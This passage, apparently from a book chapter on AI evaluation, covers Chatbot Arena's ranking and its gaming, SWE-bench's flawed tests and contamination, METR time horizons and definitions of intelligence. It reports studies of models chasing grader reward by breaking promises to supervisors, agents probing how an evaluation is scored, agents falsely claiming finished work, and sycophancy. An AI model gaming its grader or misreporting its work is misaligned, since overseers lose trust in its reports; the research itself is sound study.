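How the ability arises is much less clear. A correct answer to a physics problem might depend on remembered formulas, on the written steps, on trial and error with a computer, or on some general skill from training, and the final number doesn't show which. Chandra and colleagues removed web access and found that it mattered little for most agents. Długosz and colleagues did something similar when they used Python to do Phi-2's arithmetic. Such experiments show which parts a system can do without. To learn how the network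 adapts a formula, researchers would have to study its internal workings, as McGrath and colleagues did with AlphaZero.

Chandra and colleagues also think solving a well-defined problem comes late in research, after somebody has found a question worth asking. In their experience, current agents tend to propose problems with too much uninteresting detail and are not good at switching to an easier but equally interesting problem when the original proves too hard. They stress that they could not measure this and that other physicists may have had different experiences. A benchmark for choosing problems would be difficult to build, because physicists only partly agree on which problems are interesting.

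## Chatbot Arena: a popularity ranking under commercial pressure

Much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a tactful email or a holiday plan, has no right answer, unlike a physics problem or a proof, so a program can't mark it against an answer key. On Chatbot Arena, a public website that university researchers opened in April 2023, users judge the answers to their own questions. Its ranking became the one AI companies most wanted to lead, and in April 2025 Meta took second place with a model it had not released.

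### From votes to ratings

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types any prompt and gets answers from two models, labelled only A and B. They can continue the conversation for as long as they like, then vote for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so reputation can't influence it. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 90,000 people had cast 240,000 votes by January 2024, and that the crowd's votes agreed well with those of experts. Visitors keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak.

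Arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 that also ranks players in sports. It gives each language model a strength $\xi$ and sets the probability that A wins a vote against B at

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\xi_A - \xi_B)}}$$

A computer finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. The leaderboard then stretches them onto the scale of chess ratings, where the same formula reads

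$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

A 100-point lead therefore means winning 64% of votes, ignoring ties. If model A leads model B by 100 points and B leads model C by 100, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time, even if voters have never compared the two.

It can predict this only because it describes each model by a single number, as Recht and colleagues did to explain the stable ranking on ImageNet. If a model is good at code and bad at poetry, its rating depends on how many visitors ask for poems.

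### The best of 27

AI companies can test unreleased models on Arena under anonymous labels, see the scores privately and then decide which model to release. If a company tests 27 equally good variants, the highest measured rating will on average be about two standard errors above their true rating, by luck alone.

The size of this effect in points depends on the number of votes. In June 2026, Arena (2026) listed a score of 1431 ± 7 for one model with 8,173 votes. If that is the usual 95% interval, the standard error is about 3.6 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 7 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the minimum under Arena's current rules, it would score about 20 points too high.

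This is the regressional form of Goodhart's law, and its effect shrinks as votes accumulate. If the winning variant keeps its original 1,000 votes and collects 9,000 new ones, only about a tenth of the boost from luck remains in its rating. Even the full 20 points would raise its chance of winning a vote only from 50% to 53%. But companies advertise a new model's rank on the day they release it, and 20 points can raise it several places.

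Real variants aren't equally good, though. If one writes friendlier answers and people like that, choosing it raises the rating, and the gain will persist as new votes come in. Whether the company has chosen a better model depends on how well voters' tastes match quality.

### What the companies were doing

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million Arena comparisons. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, an AI company that suspected Arena of showing its models too rarely. They found that Meta tested 27 private variants in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. The counts are approximate because, as TechCrunch pointed out, the researchers identified the anonymous models by asking each one who had made it.

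For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers also entered the same Cohere model twice without telling the organisers. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' scores differed by less than the margin of error. That's true, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the random variation.

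The two sides disagree more seriously about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues describe the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena objected that they had chosen the spread between variants arbitrarily, and estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each. Scaling the June 2026 interval to that case gives about 13, so LMArena seems to be right about how much luck alone can add. A gain of 50 or 100 points would require variants that really differ in their appeal to voters. LMArena sees no harm in gains of that kind, since "a good benchmark should help people find the best model".

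Companies also get data from Arena, because they see the prompts visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of this data and Google 19.2%, compared with 29.7% for 83 open-weight models combined. LMArena complained that the study undercounted open models, which it put at 40.9%. The difference is mostly a matter of definitions, since adding the study's separate figure for fully open-source models to the 29.7% gives 38.6%. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of all comparisons, while the highest figure for the startup Reka was 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience.

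To find out what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters three times, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data. They tested it on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena visitors, with GPT-4o judging its answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B:

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
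|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In Arena votes, the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% would be worth about 205 rating points. But LMArena says the experiment supports no claim about the Arena itself because nobody voted in it. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard's ranking has a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but training a model on Arena conversations is the kind of pressure that could break that correlation. Some of the gain would probably appear in human votes, though it's hard to say how much.

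"The Leaderboard Illusion" infers from the flat MMLU scores that the model had learned little of general use. MMLU is a poor test of this, because a model that had learned to write better letters would do no better on multiple-choice questions about law. Training on Arena data is training on the test task, but it may also teach something useful, just as the mathematics problems used to prepare models for GSM8K may. Some of the benefit could also come from repeated prompts, since 7.3% of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

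### Llama 4

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in early April 2025. Its announcement, reproduced in Willison's *llama 4*, cited an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version". That version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the version people could download. Arena added the downloadable version a few days later, and it ranked 32nd, The Decoder reported in *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The older models above it included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

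In the news report *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized" to "optimize for human preference". A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimised for chat.

Luck is unlikely to explain a difference of 30 places, since Cohere's identical copies landed only a few places apart. Meta had tuned one version to win votes and released another. The released version did respectably by other measures. *Llama 4 Maverick*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that it ranked 15th of 101 models at launch on the organisation's index, which combines many benchmarks.

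Arena has since changed its rules. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score before releasing a model publicly to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. If the company releases a different one, Arena removes the score. Since September 2025, Arena has also marked a privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

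These rules deal with swapped models and lucky scores, but they don't stop a company from using Arena to find out which style of answer wins the most votes. Companies can still test several variants privately, and Arena gives them conversation data to help improve their models. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every variant's score and suggested a limit of three variants at a time.

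### What wins votes

Arena's own team showed in August 2024 that style affects votes. They added a term for it to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \xi_A - \xi_B + \gamma z$$

Here $z$ is the difference in length between the two answers, and $\gamma$, estimated from the votes, is how much length helps. The full version had similar terms for headings, bold text and lists, but length had by far the largest effect. With the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

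For example, suppose A beats B in 64% of votes, a lead of 100 points, and A's answers are always longer. Suppose also that if the two models were equally strong, the same difference in length would give A 57% of the votes. Length then accounts for 49 of the 100 points, and the corrected lead is 51.

The correction can remove credit that longer answers earned by explaining more, and it misses any feature that nobody thought to count. One correction also doesn't suit every kind of question. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 the team found that style had different effects on answers based on web searches, and went back to the plain formula for those while it investigated.

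Two biases came up in May 2026 in a new type of comparison, which interrupts an ordinary chat. People tended to favour the answer on the left, and also models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added terms to correct for both. Being on the left can't make an answer better, so correcting for position, unlike correcting for length, doesn't risk removing real quality.

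The evidence on flattery comes mainly from outside Arena. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic analysed people's choices between pairs of chatbot answers and found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively, and said that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Flattery is harder to correct for than length, because somebody has to decide whether a compliment was deserved.

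*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive a model is to typical users. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes the milder criticism that votes favour answers that seem helpful and only weakly reward accuracy, honesty and safety. This seems closer to the truth. People can judge fairly well whether an email sounds right or a web page works, but they are worse at judging answers to questions they asked because they didn't know.

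### A crowded top in late 2026

In the week of 16–22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking with 1527 points, according to 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary in Chinese. Another Gemini 4 model was second with 1520. Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, 24 points behind the leader, which corresponds to winning about 47% of votes against it. Only two points separated seventh place from tenth. A few votes can matter when gaps are this small. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing a handful of votes can change the order at the top.

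Claude Opus 4.6, which had joined the leaderboard in February, also had 1503 points. Either Anthropic's models had barely improved at ordinary conversation in nine months, or voters could no longer notice the improvement. The prompts are probably part of the reason. In the 2024 data they averaged 95 tokens, and most conversations ended after one exchange. Two strong models will both answer an easy question well, so voters are left to choose by style.

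Models with similar Arena scores can differ greatly in price and in how well they do harder work. In September, Arena listed Claude Fable 5 at 1506 points and $40 per million tokens, and the open-weight GLM-5.3-Flash at 1475 points and $0.21. A 31-point gap implies that voters would prefer Fable 5 only 54% of the time, though it cost 190 times as much. Gemini 3.8 Flash was only 13 points behind Fable 5, yet it did far worse than the leading systems on TheoPhysEval's physics problems.

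According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), Arena reports more than 10 million monthly users and, as of June 2026, $100 million in annualised revenue from a paid evaluation service. The companies it ranks are obvious customers for such a service, which is a reason to want the votes and methods open to inspection. Arena does publish its ranking code and part of its data.

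### What the votes measure

Other researchers have adopted Arena's method of blind paired votes to compare models on code completion, scientific questions and, in *DSArena* (2026), whole data-analysis reports. It is harder to name a technique for building better models that came out of the competition for votes, and the ratings don't show how a model produces its answers.

The votes depend on voters' biases and standards. People like long answers, and on some tests they favor the one on the left. Their standards also change over time. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) studies this using public judgments of models that stayed the same. Arena's ratings can't show such a change because they only compare models with each other. If everyone became more demanding, "both are bad" votes would increase, but the ranking could stay the same.

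The ranking is a fairly good measure of what its users like, at least once new votes have replaced the lucky ones. Pleasing people is also part of a chatbot's job. But the users aren't a random sample of the public. Singh and colleagues say they are disproportionately software developers, and mention a set of 33,000 prompts with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer.

Votes are a worse guide when the user can't see what the model did. Arena has ranked AI agents since June 2026, using signs such as whether people download the files an agent makes. It also counts failures such as unauthorised actions and claims to have finished work that an agent hasn't done. Until November it relied on users' objections to find these failures. Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026) records that Arena then began using AI judges from several companies to review whole sessions. Most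 models' measured failure rates went up, partly because of stricter definitions, but most of the additional coverage came from reading the full sessions, including actions users hadn't noticed.

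## SWE-bench: passing the tests and doing the work

Users of Chatbot Arena often couldn't see what an agent had done. Software is easier to check, because a program can run the code and compare the result with the right one. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for AI programmers, gives models faults from real software and uses automated tests to decide whether they have repaired them. By February 2026 the best models passed the tests on about four in five problems. But when METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, showed passing repairs by slightly older models to people who maintain the software, the maintainers would have rejected about half.

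### From bug report to benchmark

The problems come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone who finds a fault in a program describes it in an "issue". Someone else writes a patch, a set of changes to the code, and submits it as a pull request. One of the project's maintainers reviews the patch and, if it is good enough, merges it into the program. Patches usually come with unit tests, short pieces of code that run part of the program and check the result.

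*SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 of these issues and their repairs from 12 popular Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs two groups of tests that the model hasn't seen. Tests in the first group failed before the human repair and passed after it, so they show whether the fault is gone. Tests in the second group passed before and after, so they show whether the patch has broken anything else. The model gets credit only if every test passes. In October 2023 the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the problems.

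Some of the failures were the benchmark's fault. Some issues were ambiguous, some tests required details that the issue never mentioned, and some tests passed or failed depending on how the computer was set up. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tried to fix this in 2024. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. An accurate score had a practical use because, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the ability to complete software tasks without help was a key part of how the company rated the risk of its models acting autonomously.

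The leading models solved 40–52% of the Verified problems in early 2025. The record reached 74.9% around August 2025 and 80.9% by February 2026.

### One bug, two wrong verdicts

A problem from SymPy, a mathematics library, can illustrate both ways in which tests mislead. One of SymPy's functions looks for whole numbers $x$ that satisfy

$$x^n \equiv a \pmod p$$

meaning that $x^n$ and $a$ leave the same remainder after division by $p$. A user noticed that it missed an answer for $a = 289$, $n = 5$ and $p = 17$. Since 289 is 17 × 17, it leaves no remainder, and neither does $0^5$, so 0 should be among the answers.

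A good patch would include 0 whenever $a$ is a multiple of $p$, while a bad one might include it only when $a$ is 289. If the user's example were the only test, both patches would pass, but the bad one would still miss the answer 0 when $a$ is 34. Another patch might get every answer right but copy the same code into five places. No test of the answers would catch that, but a maintainer would probably object.

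SymPy's actual tests have the opposite fault. The programmer who added the missing zero fixed two other bugs in the same pull request, and the tests cover all three. The benchmark's description mentions only the zero, so models often fix exactly what it describes and then fail. In another problem, from the code-checking tool pylint, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description. A model that gives its function any other name fails, even if its patch works.

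### Why OpenAI stopped reporting the score

To see how common such faults were, OpenAI audited the 138 Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5% of all the problems audited, the tests required unnecessary details, as in the pylint case, and in 18.8% they checked for something the description had left out, as in SymPy's. The other flawed problems had miscellaneous faults.

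OpenAI had picked the problems that models found hardest, so we can't apply the 59.4% to the whole benchmark. But that share amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every fair problem and none of these 82 would score at most 84%, and the record was already 80.9%.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. These added 6.2 points to its score, slightly more than the record had risen in the previous six months. The tests for one of them, from the website-building toolkit Django, required an `edit_only` parameter that the problem description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, so its training data had apparently contained information about the repair.

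OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every problem, for up to 15 turns each, to see what they remembered. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash all reproduced parts of some descriptions or solutions. Gemini gave the exact code change when given only a problem's identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions and might have revealed parts of them in its questions, so another model checked the strongest cases for hints. OpenAI doesn't report how many problems each model remembered, which makes it hard to say how much contamination raised the scores.

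In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores because of the faulty tests and contamination, and advised other developers to stop too. OpenAI had little to lose by stopping, since Anthropic's models had held the record for most of the benchmark's history. But its evidence covered its own models as well, and Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "flawed".

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A review led by AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. The company estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

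A model can score 80% even if 30% of the tasks are broken, because some broken tasks can still be solved. The engineers found that tests for 9.4% of the tasks were too weak to catch incomplete repairs. A model can also guess an unstated requirement or remember it. The score therefore contains errors in both directions, and adding or subtracting a few points can't correct it.

### What maintainers would accept

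For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR looked for bad patches that pass the tests, whereas OpenAI was mainly concerned with good patches that fail. METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 issues, and 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged. METR didn't tell the maintainers who or what had written each patch.

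The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although all of them had been accepted the first time. To allow for this, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would get 50%. Even then, the models' scores averaged 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

Some of the rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke different parts of the program or failed to fix the fault. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its patches, because many of the additional passing ones were badly written. Its higher score counted as progress in solving issues, and it did reflect some progress, since a working but badly written patch is easier to improve than a broken one.

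METR also found weak evidence that acceptance was improving about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. The difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only models that had held the record.

The comparison put the models at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. METR thinks better instructions might solve many of the problems. On the other hand, the maintainers agreed to overlook missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the rejection rate may be quite different for current models.

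METR's study and OpenAI's audit seem to disagree about how often the tests reject correct patches, but they measured different things. The maintainers in METR's study checked some patches that had failed the tests, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one of 27 issues. OpenAI picked the hardest problems and checked whether a correct patch *could* fail. Even when a test is unfair, the patch it rejects may be wrong anyway. With only 27 issues, the true rate of wrong rejections could also be several times higher than METR's figure.

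### The harness problem

Published SWE-bench scores are harder to compare because companies may test their models with different harnesses. The harness determines how a model searches the files, whether it can run the code and how long it can keep trying.

Epoch AI runs the benchmark itself, but that doesn't entirely solve the problem. It warns on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that it significantly upgraded its harness in February 2026. A model tested after the upgrade might therefore beat one tested before it partly because of the software around the model.

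Epoch AI also uses only 484 of the 500 problems, the ones it has confirmed run properly on its computers. A model that can solve 400 of the 500 could score anywhere from 79.3% to 82.6%, depending on which 16 problems are missing. That range is more than half as large as the six-point rise in the record between August 2025 and February 2026.

### Longer tasks

SWE-bench's faults don't mean that the models stopped improving. METR has another way to measure progress, which it calls the time horizon. It times skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve of the form

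$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where $t$ is the time people need, $h$ is the model's horizon and $\beta$ is how sharply its success falls as tasks get longer. If $h$ is 8 hours and $\beta$ is 1, the model completes 80% of two-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks. The horizon measures the tasks' difficulty for people. The model itself may finish an eight-hour task in minutes, or fail at it.

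Like SWE-bench, METR's older collection of tasks became too easy. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the collection had few very long tasks, and that METR had often estimated how long they take humans instead of measuring it.

METR therefore added harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. They estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

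The rate of progress seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis, allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could more than double the horizons or cut them by more than half. The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

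Each doubling of the time horizon also doesn't represent the same increase in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people half an hour are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. A model therefore needs fairly little improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, but much more to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but most of the growth since March 2025 has been above the range where difficulty barely rises.

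These errors are too small to account for a rise from one hour to 27. New tasks also make it less likely that the models had already seen the solutions, as they had for some of SWE-bench. The models' programming ability was improving quickly, even though their SWE-bench scores were inflated.

### Training a model on the score

Much of this improvement came from using automatic checks for training as well as for testing. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts a task many times and a program scores each attempt. Training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely. The aim is to find the model weights $\theta$ that maximise the average reward

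$$J(\theta) = E_{a \sim \pi_\theta}[R(a)]$$

where $a$ is an attempt by the model $\pi_\theta$. In the simplest version for software, $R(a)$ is 1 if the patch passes every test and 0 if it doesn't. A clear patch and a clumsy one earn the same reward if both pass.

SWE-bench's format suits this kind of training well. *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) extended it to seven programming languages, with 1,632 problems for testing models and 4,723 similar ones for reinforcement learning. Models trained on the second set practice the same task they are tested on, which can teach them real programming along with any habits that happen to satisfy unit tests.

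It can also teach a model to pursue the score itself. Such a model behaves just like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader, the program that scores it, rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart by changing what a model believes about its grader.

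The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers measured

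$$\text{gap} = R_{\text{grader rewards finishing}} - R_{\text{grader rewards honesty}}$$

where $R$ is how often a copy broke its promise. A model that follows the leadership should have a negative gap, and one that ignores both should have a gap near zero.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

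The late version broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw the documents. It became honest mainly when it learned that the grader rewarded honesty.

Højmark and colleagues ran a similar experiment with harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead contrasted users' preferences with the leadership's, its behaviour changed little. This makes it unlikely that the later versions were simply quicker to adopt any preference they had read about.

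To check the method, the researchers also trained three other models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. The o3 results show that reinforcement learning can strengthen the tendency, but they don't show how often a released model behaves this way. They come from one training run on coding tasks, the trend was stronger on some tasks than others, and the versions had no safety training.

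In the earlier cases, researchers and companies chased the score. Here the model chases it too, which is what Gao and colleagues meant by adversarial Goodhart. METR found in August 2026 that OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had acted largely to learn how the evaluation was scored.

### How far the method carries

Training against checkable rewards transfers, at least among tasks that a program can check. The method predates SWE-bench, since AlphaZero had already learned from only the results of its own games. Software repairs gave developers a large supply of realistic tasks for the same kind of training, and the ability carried over to METR's harder tasks.

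It's less clear how far these gains extend beyond tasks with easily checked answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where programs can easily check the answers. It found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, which tests models without external tools, though it had too little early data to be sure. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

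METR's November update included some tasks that are hard to score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new evaluations for AI, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues do find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks, though they are further behind on these than on tasks that are easier to score.

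Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found something similar when testing six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is enormous. He compares an estimated benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, at an 80% success rate, with internal data from OpenAI and Google. The benchmark figure is 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. But Naam extrapolated the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index. METR's own figure of 27 hours is for a 50% success rate, and the figure for 80% must be lower, so part of the gap comes from the extrapolation. Some of the company requests may also have been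 impossible to complete. The data still give good reason to doubt that a model with a 27-hour horizon can take over a programmer's work for three days.

SWE-bench also showed that repairing a fault and contributing to a project are different jobs. It runs unit tests that programmers wrote to check one particular change, but it omits the review a maintainer would do before merging the code. Developers could restore some of that judgement by having people or other models grade the code's quality, but a model can also learn to write whatever those graders rate highly.

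## Attempts to define intelligence as a measurable quantity

Goodhart's law applies only when a measure differs from the thing people care about. On SWE-bench, for example, a patch can pass the tests without being a good repair. If researchers could express intelligence itself as a number, raising that number would mean making machines more intelligent. They have proposed at least three candidates: the reward an agent can earn across all possible environments, its efficiency at learning new skills, and a common factor behind its scores on many tests.

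### Reward in every possible environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To make this mathematical, they describe an agent that sends actions to an environment and gets back observations and rewards. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and pays the agent a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, always guessing one head wins half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent agent should notice and change its guess.

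An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward, added up over all environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $\mu$ is an environment, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1. $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within these bounds. It includes chess, mazes and infinitely many environments that nobody would think of. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight in the sum.

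Legg and Hutter could not weight infinitely many environments equally. They gave simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the rule that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. IQ tests rely on the same rule. People asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives those four numbers for $k = 1$ to $4$, then 58 for $k = 5$.

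By this measure Deep Blue has very little intelligence. It earns a high reward in one environment with a small weight and is useless elsewhere, so a simple program that remembers which actions earned rewards would score higher. The highest score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every environment consistent with what it has seen, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or, in general, calculate $K$. Confirming that a program is the shortest requires knowing what every shorter program produces, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can identify which ones.

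A more serious problem is that the weights depend on an arbitrary choice. Suppose there were only two environments, a maze whose shortest program takes 2 bits and a card game whose shortest program takes 4. (Real programs are much longer.) The maze then has a weight of $2^{-2} = 1/4$ and the card game $2^{-4} = 1/16$. One agent is good at cards and the other at mazes:

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward at cards | Total if maze = 2 bits, cards = 4 | Total if maze = 4 bits, cards = 2 |
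|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card player | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.106 | 0.238 |
| Maze runner | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |

Exchanging the two lengths reverses the ranking, even though neither the agents nor the environments need to change. $K$ counts bits in a particular programming language, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine, and a language with a built-in command for shuffling cards makes the programs for card games shorter. When researchers measure the complexity of a long string, the choice of language hardly matters, because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another. But here the complexity is in an exponent, so a translator of only 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

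Legg and Hutter acknowledged this, but expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that for any program an agent might follow, some reference machine gives that program almost the highest possible score, even if it does nothing. A reference machine can also make AIXI fail. For example, it can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment that gives no reward forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and the maximum reward forever after any other first action. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective".

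The proof shows only that some choices of machine give silly rankings, and nobody would choose such a machine except to make this point. But nobody has found a principled way to exclude those machines. Markus Müller tried to identify the most natural machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, but the calculation had no solution. Requiring a short translator to and from an ordinary programming language still leaves the choice of language arbitrary.

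*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decision-making but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. This objection seems fair, because the razor is advice on choosing between explanations of the same evidence, and it doesn't obviously follow that success in simple worlds should count for more. Legg and Hutter answer that an agent should on average do better by preferring simple explanations, so that preference is part of what they mean by intelligence.

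Legg and Hutter offered only a definition, but suggested that a test could run agents in a large random sample of environments. Legg and Veness (2011) worked on making the measure practical in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Legg and Hutter also describe an older test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, which asks people to continue letter sequences of known complexity. The sequence "a, d, g, j" (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" (next letter g), which interleaves two patterns, has a complexity of 12. These numbers can be calculated because the C-Test's version of complexity counts a program's running time as well as its length.

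Any such test is a benchmark, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Legg and Hutter make roughly this point when they compare intelligence to randomness. They say that someone can construct a regular sequence that passes every existing test for randomness, and that the right response is to improve the tests and keep the definition.

### Learning a lot from a little

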